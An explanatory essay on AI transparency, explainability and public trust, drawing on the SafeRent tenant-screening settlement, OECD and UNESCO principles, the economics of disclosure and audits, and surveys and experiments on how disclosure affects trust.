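# Transparency and Explainability of AI as Conditions for Public Trust, Democratic Values and Human Rights

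## What transparency, explainability and trust mean

Transparency and explainability are two principles that governments, companies and international bodies have set for artificial intelligence (AI). *Transparency* means making information about an AI system available, including whether an organisation is using it, what it can do, where it fails and how its developers built it. A single act of transparency, such as a label on a chatbot or a published test report, is a *disclosure*. *Explainability* is the capacity to tell people, in terms they can use, how a system reached a particular output, such as a decision to refuse a loan. Both principles appear in the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, and in a recommendation that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted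 in 2021. Supporters expect the two principles to build public trust in AI and to protect democracy and human rights.

### A refused tenancy

In 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard, applied for a flat in an eastern Massachusetts suburb. Her credit score was low, but her landlord of 17 years vouched that she paid her rent on time. She also held a government housing voucher that would have covered nearly 70% of the rent, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2022), a group on the plaintiffs' side of the later lawsuit. In May the management company emailed her that a screening service, SafeRent, had turned her down. SafeRent had scored her 324, and she needed at least 443. According to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), SafeRent's 11-page report gave the score and a recommendation to decline, but didn't explain how the company had calculated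 the score or what it meant. Louis sent references from two landlords. The reply began "We do not accept appeals", as quoted in Bedayn's *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (2024).

Louis and another applicant sued on behalf of more than 400 Black and Hispanic voucher holders, alleging that the score gave too much weight to credit history and did not account for the vouchers. SafeRent settled in November 2024 for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers for five years.

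Louis knew that a program had scored her, which many applicants never learn, and she knew her score and the threshold, but not which facts about her had counted or whether her voucher was among them. She also had nobody to argue with, and it was unclear who had made the decision. The management company blamed SafeRent in its email. SafeRent's report indicated that the management company had set the threshold, and SafeRent's lawyers later told the court that landlords had the final say.

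A regulator looking for discrimination would learn little from Louis's file alone. Even if SafeRent had accurately told Louis that card debt lowered her score, that would not show whether the company scored Black and Hispanic voucher holders lower than white applicants who paid their rent equally well. To find out, an investigator needs scores and outcomes for many applicants, the data and tests behind the score, and perhaps access to the software. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), which several federal agencies issued, warns that opacity often makes it harder even for developers and businesses to know whether a system is fair.

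Even renters and voters who have not been refused a home need to know how common tenant screening scores are, how well they predict unpaid rent and who checks them, because those facts bear on whether to allow the practice at all. Some of this information comes from outside groups. *Screened out of housing* (2024), by the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that almost two thirds of 400 surveyed landlords in California had received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Landlords often relied on the score more than on the accompanying background report.

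In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) base their definition of transparency on this variety of needs. They argue that a system is transparent to someone in a given role, to the degree that its structure can settle the questions that person has a legitimate reason to ask, and is never simply transparent or opaque. They developed the idea using an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adoption. A rejected candidate asks why she was rejected, a recruiter asks how the tool produced its scores, and an auditor asks whether it treated all candidates equally.

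Their definition helps explain Louis's case. The answer to "why 443?" is not in SafeRent's software, because the management company chose the number. Only someone who can see both organisations can find it. The definition is a minimum, since Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the person can understand the answer she gets.

Current transparency practices appear to serve people who build AI or make policy better than people who use it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, mainly assurance about accuracy and privacy. Yet only 28% of users said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited some respondents through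 personal networks, so these percentages may not represent users and builders at large.

### Systems in general and single decisions

Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguishes a global explanation of how a system works overall from a local explanation of one prediction or decision. "SafeRent gives credit history a lot of weight" would be a global explanation, and "Your card debt lowered your score by 60 points" would be a local one. Either can exist without the other. A company could give every applicant a reason for her score but never publish how often its scores are wrong, or it could publish thorough test results but not explain individual scores. Explainability concerns local explanations, while transparency covers both kinds.

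An *interpretable model* needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. For example, a tenant score might start at 300, add 20 points for each year of rent paid on time and subtract 50 for each unpaid debt. An applicant with ten good years and two debts scores 300 + 200 − 100 = 400. If the threshold is 443, she can see that she is 43 points short and that clearing one debt would raise her score to 450. She can also see that the formula leaves out vouchers, and object to that.

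Nobody can work through the calculation of a large neural network in this way. For such models, developers usually use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. This account can be clear but wrong. Weller therefore considers explanations broadly good for society only if they are *faithful*, meaning that they accurately convey how the system works without hiding important details. Weller describes testing faithfulness in practice as an open problem.

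Writers on AI use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" in different ways. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats explainability and interpretability as two components of transparency, while acknowledging that the terms have no clear universal definition. In an influential 2018 scheme, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton instead treats interpretability as the broader term, with transparency and post-hoc explanation as branches of it. Even specialists make mistakes with these terms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), a book chapter, carries one correction about Lipton's scheme and another about a definition of "explainability" that Doshi-Velez and Kim had written for "interpretability". When a law or a company promises transparency, explainability or interpretability, people cannot tell from the word alone what they will receive.

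### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system that she cannot fully check. *Trustworthiness* means deserving that reliance, and it depends on both the system and the people who run it. The management company trusted SafeRent's score enough to refuse all appeals against it, but Louis's lawyers disputed whether the score deserved that trust. Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the system's reliability.

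An explanation can change how much people trust a system without changing how trustworthy the system is. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary and notes that they can differ. For example, a company may explain a decision so that users feel comfortable and keep using the product, which benefits the company but may not benefit the users.

He illustrates the danger with a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had researchers ask to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of requests succeeded. When they gave a real reason, that they were in a rush, 94% did. When they said "because I have to make copies", which told the listener nothing, 93% did. The experiment shows that the form of an explanation can get people to comply even when the content is missing. It does not show that people would accept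 an empty explanation for a refused tenancy, because letting someone go first at a photocopier is a small favour and is not the same as trusting a machine.

### OECD Principle 1.3

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for trustworthy AI, and Principle 1.3 is the one on transparency and explainability. The Recommendation has no legal force, though governments that adhere to it make a political commitment. Its principles apply to "AI actors", a term for everyone with an active role in a system's life, from developers to the organisations that operate it. Both SafeRent and the management company would qualify. Since a revision in May 2024, Principle 1.3 has called on AI actors to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" for four purposes:

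- to help people understand in general terms how AI systems work, what their capabilities are and where their limitations lie;
- to make people aware that they are interacting with AI, including at work;
- "where feasible and useful", to let people understand an output that affects them, through plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind it;
- to enable people whom an output harms to challenge it.

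Measured against this list, Louis received the notice that software had been involved, and little else.

In 2024 the OECD added capabilities and limitations to the information it asks for about AI systems in general, but it also added the qualifier "where feasible and useful". The 2019 text tied plain information about factors and logic directly to a person's ability to challenge the outcome. The 2024 text ties that information to understanding instead, and does not specify what a person challenging the outcome should receive. Read literally, it might allow a company to give a rejected applicant an address for complaints, decide that reasons were not feasible, and consider its duty done.

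In the OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, explainability means giving people easy-to-understand information that they can use to challenge an outcome, notably the factors and logic behind it "to the extent practicable". The commentary cautions that explainability can reduce accuracy, weaken privacy and raise costs. It does not generally call for companies to publish source code or proprietary datasets.

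### UNESCO's preconditions

UNESCO tied transparency to human rights more closely. All 193 of its member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, and they apply it voluntarily. The official booklet, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes transparency and explainability as "often essential preconditions" for the respect, protection and promotion of human rights. The best-known phrase from the text, "essential preconditions", omits the qualifier "often".

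The level of transparency and explainability should suit an AI system's context and impact, and may have to be lowered to protect privacy, safety or security. A lack of transparency could undermine people's ability to challenge decisions and may thereby infringe their right to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

Within those limits, UNESCO asks organisations to tell people when AI informs or makes a decision. People should have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and should be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. A decision should come with a meaningful explanation if its effect on a person is lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise more than low-risk. UNESCO also goes further than the OECD by saying that organisations may have to share code and datasets when the threat to human rights is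 serious.

Information can be a precondition for an effective remedy without guaranteeing one. Louis could have received a perfect breakdown of her 324 points and still have faced a company that did not accept appeals. She also lacked *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. UNESCO's call for a designated member of staff is an attempt to provide it.

People sometimes have protection without an explanation. The SafeRent settlement, for example, takes the score out of decisions about voucher holders, which protects applicants who will never learn how SafeRent calculated its scores.

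### Three claims in one

Statements that AI needs transparency and explainability tend to run together three claims, which call for different evidence and could turn out differently.

One claim is that disclosure raises trust. UNESCO writes that transparency aims to "foster trust", and the OECD's commentary refers to measures to "increase acceptance and trust". This is a psychological prediction, which researchers can test by giving a disclosure to some people, withholding it from others and comparing how much each group trusts the system. It could easily prove false, because an honest disclosure includes the system's faults.

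Another is that disclosure lets people tell which systems deserve trust. This corresponds to UNESCO's demand that people have "good reason to trust" AI, and testing it requires at least two systems of different quality. Suppose people rate their trust in two tenant-screening tools at 50 out of 100, but one tool is right nine times in ten and the other six times in ten. If disclosure raises both ratings to 70, trust has increased but people are no better at telling the tools apart. If it moves the better tool to 70 and the worse one to 20, average trust falls from 50 to 45, but people can now tell which tool is better. In a study that reported only the average, the first disclosure would look like a success and the second like a failure.

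The remaining claim is that people cannot exercise certain rights without the information. UNESCO makes this claim about the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and extends a version of it to democratic government, where public scrutiny depends on knowing what officials do with AI. The claim does not depend on how people feel about AI. An explanation that lowered Louis's trust in SafeRent might still have given her what she needed to contest her score. Assessing the claim means taking a particular right, working out what a person must know to use it, and asking whether some other safeguard would protect her just as well.

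## How disclosure can make trust justified

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that public debate about trust has the wrong aim. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls more trust "not an intelligent aim in this life". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in anyone else. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had misplaced their trust.

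People need evidence to place trust well, and opinion polls don't supply it. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill separates attitudes from judgements. A 2007 British poll found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Those are attitudes to whole professions, and people can hold them without evidence. A patient deciding whether to believe her own doctor is making a judgement, and she needs some evidence of that doctor's honesty, competence and reliability. A poll on trust in "AI" has the same weakness, since a person can sensibly trust a spam filter and distrust a tenant-screening score.

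Openness can fail to supply the evidence. O'Neill gives the example of long, complex medical consent forms. A patient's signature protects the doctor from liability, but patients who cannot follow the form are no better able to judge the treatment. Simplifying information can also hide differences that matter. School league tables are easy to read because they treat a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other, which few people believe. *A Point of View*, a BBC essay, adds that even people who find and understand published information may not be able to work out whether to trust it. This problem is the hardest to solve by publishing more, because readers must also decide whether to trust each new document.

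O'Neill also claims that public trust fell over the same two or three decades in which institutions faced ever stricter accountability. This is weaker evidence, because scandals could have caused both the new rules and the loss of trust, and she accepts that some of the malpractice was real.

### Calibrated trust

Engineers who study automation similarly argue that people's trust in a system should match its capability. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew kept relying on a navigation system that had malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See treat both as failures of calibration, since the crew trusted their system more than its capability warranted (overtrust) and the mill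 operators trusted theirs less (distrust). They advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

They add two measures that an average trust rating would miss. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a tool's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% but its users' trust drops only from 80 to 75 out of 100, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether people limit their trust to the particular function that deserves it. A landlord with specific trust might rely on a tenant-screening score for applicants with ordinary credit histories but ignore it for those with housing vouchers.

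*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to AI. It defines trusting an AI system as accepting some risk in the belief that the system will keep a particular "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating by race, and it insists that the contract be specified. The paper describes a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. Suppose this model is right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. A loan officer who learns of this pattern now has a basis for trusting the model on salaried applicants and can set it aside for the others, even though the model itself has not changed.

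Jacovi and colleagues also offer a test of whether trust is *warranted*. A user's trust is warranted if making the system worse would reduce it. A user who trusts a system because its screens look professional would trust a worse system just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even if the system happens to be good. Likewise, trust based on a published safety report is unwarranted if the company would have published the same reassuring report about a bad system.

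### How much a clean report is worth

A developer has usually tested its system and seen some of its failures, but the public has seen neither the tests nor most of the failures. The developer can narrow this gap by publishing a report. How much the report should change readers' estimate of the system's reliability depends on how often developers of reliable systems publish such reports compared with developers of unreliable ones.

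Suppose that 60 of every 100 AI systems are reliable. Developers of reliable systems publish a clean report, one showing no serious faults, 90% of the time. If nobody checks the reports, developers of unreliable systems also publish clean ones 60% of the time, because they test selectively or lie. If independent auditors check the reports and a regulator punishes false ones, developers of unreliable systems publish clean reports only 10% of the time.

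| | Clean reports on the 60 reliable systems | Clean reports on the 40 unreliable systems | Chance that a system with a clean report is reliable | Chance that a system without one is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 54 | 24 | 54/78 = 69% | 6/22 = 27% |
| Audits | 54 | 4 | 54/58 = 93% | 6/42 = 14% |

A clean report raises the probability that a system is reliable from 60% to 69% without audits, and to 93% with them. A hospital that wanted to be at least 80% sure before buying would turn down every system if there were no audits, but could buy one with a clean report if there were.

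In this example, publication raises the probability by 9 percentage points and verification raises it by another 24. Without audits, the probability would reach only 71% even if every developer of a reliable system published a clean report. If a law led every developer to publish a clean report, whether or not its system was reliable, the reports would carry no information and the probability would stay at 60%. The figures are invented, but in general a clean report is informative only to the extent that developers of unreliable systems find it hard to produce.

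Audits catch false reports and deter companies from publishing them. Suppose a false report earns a company $10 million in extra sales and the fine for publishing one is $50 million. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected fine is $2.5 million, so the company can still expect to profit from lying. If the chance is 40%, the expected fine is $20 million, which is more than the company would gain. A large fine may therefore achieve very little without inspectors to detect false reports. O'Neill likewise argues that accountability should both create incentives for trustworthy conduct and give non-experts evidence they can use, and she thinks many existing systems fail at one or both.

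A company can also make its claims more credible by accepting a cost if they prove false. *A Point of View* gives the example of a shop that promises to take back unwanted purchases with no questions asked, which a shop selling shoddy goods could hardly afford to do. A screening company could promise to compensate applicants whom it scored wrongly. But people can claim compensation only if they can tell that something went wrong, and a refused tenant often can't.

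Readers also need to know whether anyone has checked the report. People who wrongly believe that auditors have checked it will put the probability at 93% when it should be 69%. Disclosure has then produced overtrust, even if every sentence in the report they read is true.

### When silence counts as bad news

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews an economic argument, usually called *unravelling*, that companies will disclose even if no law requires them to.

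In a simple example, four companies sell screening tools that deserve quality scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Buyers know these four scores but not which company has which. If no company discloses its score, buyers value every tool at the average, 60, so the company with the 90 publishes its score. Buyers now value the three remaining tools at 50, so the company with the 70 publishes too. The average of the last two is 40, so the company with the 50 also publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. On this reasoning, a legal duty to disclose is a needless expense.

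The argument assumes that companies can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever a company publishes. Audits provide that verification, so the argument does not make the audits in the earlier example unnecessary. It also depends on several other conditions, and Dranove and Jin collect research on what happens when those conditions do not hold.

Disclosure has to be free or nearly free. If testing and publishing cost each of the four companies the equivalent of 15 points, the company with 50 points would gain only 10 by publishing, so it would not publish. Buyers could no longer tell it apart from the company with 30 points.

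Companies must also know how good their own products are. A developer that has never tested its model for racial bias has no results to report, and one that has found bias can stay silent and appear never to have tested for it. Mandatory disclosure can make this worse by discouraging testing. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects may run fewer studies, and an AI developer under a similar duty could avoid tests that might produce unfavorable results.

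Buyers have to notice when a seller withholds information and infer that it is unfavourable. Restaurants generally did not display their hygiene reports until regulators made them, which suggests that diners did not think worse of restaurants that displayed nothing. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players without repeated feedback were often not sceptical enough about what others withheld.

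Companies may also prefer that none of them disclose the truth if it would put customers off the whole product. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why every cigarette maker was reluctant to disclose long-term harm, including any whose cigarettes were less harmful than the rest.

A more basic obstacle for many AI systems is that the people harmed by errors are not the buyers. Even if Mary Louis had drawn the worst possible conclusion from SafeRent's silence about its method, the company would not have lost a sale, because its customers were landlords and management companies. Unravelling might push SafeRent to tell landlords how well its scores predict unpaid rent, but it gives the company no reason to tell applicants how often it wrongly rejects them.

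These failures are a reason to make some kinds of disclosure compulsory. But when companies are silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose can cost society more than the information is worth. Companies that must publish a measure may also improve it at the expense of what it leaves out. Dranove and Jin cite hospital report cards, which encouraged some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, if a law made AI developers publish a single accuracy figure, they might put less effort into fairness or security.

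### Aircraft and medicines

People board aircraft and take medicines that they cannot explain. An objector may say that if this is sensible, trust in AI does not require transparency or explainability either.

The usual reply is that passengers and patients rely on institutions that do have the information. Regulators examine designs and trial results that the public never sees, and investigators study crashes. Jacovi and colleagues call this *extrinsic* trust, which is based on a system's observed behaviour rather than its reasoning. It can come from expert opinion, the system's record in use or tests on selected cases. It is warranted only if both the system and its evaluation are trustworthy.

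According to Dranove and Jin, the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed exposés of meat packing and patent medicines, and Congress amended the drug laws in 1962 after accounts of babies harmed in the womb by the sleeping pill thalidomide. Patients in 1900, like patients today, took medicines they did not understand, but before these protections existed many of them were wrong to trust what they took. The comparison with medicines therefore suggests that not every user needs an explanation of every output. Transparency is still necessary, because somebody competent has to have the information and the power to act on it. The comparison also leaves open what a refused applicant needs in order to contest a decision, since a system approved for general use can still be wrong about her.

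People who rely on an institution to assess AI systems must also be able to trust the institution. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives an agency a reason to be generous. Even honest auditors may not be enough if developers can choose which results to publish. Suppose that 60% of systems are reliable, and that an honest auditor passes 90% of reliable systems and mistakenly passes 10% of unreliable ones. A developer who hires five auditors independently has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass for an unreliable system. If every developer does this and publishes only a favourable result, a system with a published pass has a 79% chance of being reliable, compared with 93% if each developer hired only one auditor. Requiring developers to register each audit in advance and publish every result would prevent this selective publication.

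Dranove and Jin find that neither competition, reputation nor outside monitoring fully corrects a certifier's bad incentives. For example, some US motor vehicle departments send anonymous testers to check car emissions inspectors, but that leaves the question of who checks the departments.

Errors are also often harder to detect in AI than in aviation. Passengers can judge aviation regulators partly by the accident record because a plane crash is hard to hide, but many AI errors leave no record. When a score wrongly marks a reliable tenant as a bad risk, the landlord turns her away and nobody learns that she would have paid. The landlord sees only the tenants who were accepted, so a tool that rejects many good applicants can still look excellent. Auditors have to look for such errors deliberately, for example by checking whether rejected applicants who rented elsewhere paid their rent.

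In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object to the idea that an audit can certify trustworthiness as a property of a system. Drawing on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which understands people through their relationships, they argue that trust develops through long-term dealings with the institutions and professionals around a system. They add that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust a system that complies with every standard.

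Their point about rational distrust fits the probability example well. Someone whose experience gives her good reason to start at 20% instead of 60% should move to only 27% after reading an unaudited clean report. An audited report would take her to 69%, the level that readers who start at 60% reach without an audit. She is reading the evidence correctly, and if similar auditors have overlooked harm to people like her before, she has reason to discount the audit too. Their objection is less persuasive against certification itself. A community can't learn how often the software is wrong from its good relationship with the developer, and without that information the relationship could lead people to trust the software when they shouldn't.

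### Seeing a system and controlling it

Auditors and regulators can also see much of a system without being able to understand or change it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that seeing inside a system enables people to understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, some concerning understanding and others power.

One of their examples is the Google photo application that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. The engineers had complete access to the design but could not say exactly where the fault lay. In their view, access to code and data may be necessary for accountability but is not sufficient. Even a complete disclosure describes a system at one moment, and its developers may change it the next week. An organisation can also comply with a disclosure rule but defeat its purpose by burying the important page among thousands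 of trivial ones.

The photo example is strong evidence against relying on inspection of a network's internals, but much weaker evidence against publishing test results, because anyone with sufficiently varied photographs could have found the fault before release without understanding the network.

Ananny and Crawford's argument about power also applies to test results. Exposure changes an organisation's conduct only if the organisation has something to lose, and they observe that companies trading in personal data have so far withstood calls for transparency. *Transparent to whom* reaches a related conclusion, that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question it.

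Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and organisations connected to the software, as well as inside it. In Louis's case, that would have meant examining both the management company and SafeRent's code. An investigator would still have needed the authority to make the management company hear appeals.

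## What surveys and experiments show about disclosure and trust

In surveys, large majorities say they want organisations to disclose their use of AI, but in experiments such disclosures often lower trust in whoever makes them. Explanations of AI outputs tend to raise trust, although in several experiments they raised trust in wrong outputs as well as right ones.

### What people say in surveys

The share of Americans who say they trust AI depends on how pollsters ask. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 5% of 1,090 adults surveyed in November 2025 had a lot of trust in information from AI and another 45% had some. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 35% trusted AI at least a fair amount. A month later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 21% of 1,397 adults thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of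 the time.

Polls taken within five months therefore put trust at a half, a third or a fifth of the public. The wording of the middle answers is a more likely cause than a collapse in trust, since Quinnipiac's figure had hardly moved in a year. In the Quinnipiac poll, 49% chose "only some of the time", and many of them could have told NORC that they had some trust.

Newer polls cover related subjects. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 39% trusted neither main party to handle it well. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

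Attitudes to AI are more positive in much of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that trust varies widely among these countries and that worry is high in the West. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that almost as many people across 32 countries were nervous about AI as excited, and people were often both. These surveys measured attitudes in O'Neill's sense rather than judgements about particular systems.

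The polls agree much more closely on disclosure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 76% of Americans want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagree. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI. *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by YouGov and the media intelligence firm Meltwater of 9,869 adults in seven countries, 86% of whom wanted brands to disclose AI-generated content.

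These answers are not predictions that disclosure would increase trust. A job applicant, for example, may want to know that AI will evaluate her so that she can object. People also predict their own reactions poorly, so measuring the effect of disclosure requires experiments. The same caution applies to NORC's finding that 80% of daily AI users have at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never use it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it.

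### When people admit to using AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. Participants in 13 experiments judged professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. In every experiment, disclosing AI use lowered trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, and that trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, 18% among investors in a firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% among clients of a graphic designer.

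Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI accurate. The researchers attribute the effect to legitimacy. People expect a person to do certain work, and using AI looks like a breach of that expectation.

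Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so disclosure can still be the better choice if exposure is likely enough. Suppose clients' trust in a designer is 100 if she says nothing and isn't exposed, 80 if she discloses her use of AI, and 60 if somebody exposes her. The fall to 80 matches the measured one, but the 60 is invented. If the chance of exposure is 20%, silence gives her an average of 92, which is better than the 80 she would get by disclosing. Disclosure is better only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. A voluntary disclosure rule will therefore tend to fail where AI use is hard to detect.

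The experiments measure trust in the person, but they don't show whether the lower trust was deserved. If professors who grade with AI read essays less carefully, students are right to trust them less, but if they grade just as well, students are penalising them for being honest. To find out which is true, researchers would have to vary the quality of the grading as well as the disclosure.

Experiments with labels on creative writing come closer to isolating prejudice against AI. *The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary, describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated stories and other pieces they believed were by an AI tool, a human or both. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, or 0.24 standard deviations. This effect is small, since a random reader who saw the AI label would give a lower rating than a random reader who didn't about 57% of the time, compared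 with 50% if the label had no effect. Readers of fiction may also care about authorship for its own sake, so the penalty may not carry over to texts such as medical leaflets.

Readers may also judge the writer and the text separately. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Rae in which a label did not change trust in the quality of a text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

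Labelling some content can change how people judge the content without labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. The same paper describes an "implied truth effect" from research on warnings about disputed content, in which people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning. If some publishers ignore a labelling rule, their unlabelled fakes could therefore seem more credible because other content is labelled. This risk applies to the EU rules on AI-generated content, which took effect in August 2026 according to Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency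 Changes Creativity* (2026).

### How much detail to give

People may distrust a bare AI label because it leaves them to imagine the worst, so a fuller account might reassure them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* with news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the results of 34. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. In two later sessions, one group saw a one-line disclosure above each article, while the other saw a paragraph with a list of what the AI had done, a statement that human editors had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

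| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, from 3 to 15 | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Political articles only | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Lifestyle articles only | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Articles whose source readers chose to check | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles by about three quarters of a point, a statistically significant drop, but had no effect on trust in political articles. The drop in subscriptions was significant only for articles that AI had largely written, where the rate was 22%, or about four people in that group.

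The study's design leaves other explanations open. The session without disclosure always came first, so tiredness or familiarity with the task could account for some of the differences. The researchers also excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure despite instructions to do so, and ordinary readers would overlook far more disclosures. The longer disclosure also differed in content. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned "an extra layer" of editing, while the paragraph listed structuring, language and fact-check suggestions. Readers may have reacted to the impression that AI had done more, rather than to the added detail.

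About two thirds of the participants nevertheless preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of opening a fuller account. Prajod and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between trust and readers' wish for transparency, and suggest that newsrooms could favour concise disclosures. That advice suits newsrooms that want to maintain trust better than it suits readers. Participants checked more sources after a disclosure, as they should if AI-written news contains more errors. In interviews, however, they mostly attributed their checking to interest in the topic, so it is weak evidence of either distrust or care.

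*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI credits on social media images, found that participants could approve of a disclosure and still not believe the picture. The paper suggests that lower trust in an image's authenticity may be an appropriate response to learning how it was made, a conclusion that many of these experiments leave out. For example, a viewer who learns that a photograph of a flood was AI-generated should stop treating it as evidence of a flood.

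### Explanations and average trust

Research on explainability assumes that people will trust a system more if it comes with reasons. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper. Explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

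The studies' results also vary widely around the average. According to Atf and Lewis, about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The spread they report implies that the true correlation in a new setting would probably lie between 0.01 and 0.38. The link between explanations and trust is therefore almost absent in some settings and fairly substantial in others.

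A correlation does not establish that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer, and developers who explain a system may also have built a better one. The studies also differed in method. Sixty used questionnaires, while 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, whose results are difficult to reduce to one coefficient.

More fundamentally, the figure doesn't measure whether the trust was deserved. Atf and Lewis recognise this problem and quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who write that interpretable models can produce distrust as well as trust.

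People's trust in a tool sometimes depends more on who made it than on how it is explained. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool to calculate their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the explanation of its data, methods and limits, but they trusted it mainly because they knew that researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit.

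### Decisions by public bodies

Unlike readers of a news article, people refused by a government office cannot go elsewhere. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a scholar of public administration, tested two kinds of transparency in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). Participants read about an algorithm's part in either a visa refusal or a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could examine the algorithm and whether the decision was explained.

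Explanations affected trust more than access did, and part of the effect extended to trust in the human official as well as the algorithm. But the effects were not equally robust in the two cases, so an agency cannot assume that an explanation that reassures visa applicants will reassure people it suspects of fraud. The weak effect of access on trust is a poor argument against giving it, because outside experts use access to find faults, and a survey of people reading a short scenario cannot show what those experts would have found.

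Experiments on trust in human officials have found similar effects. In *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), Jenny de Fine Licht gave people different amounts of information about how a health service sets priorities between patients. Openness tended to weaken general trust in health care, possibly because many participants had not realised that such rationing takes place. If so, their trust fell because they understood the system more accurately.

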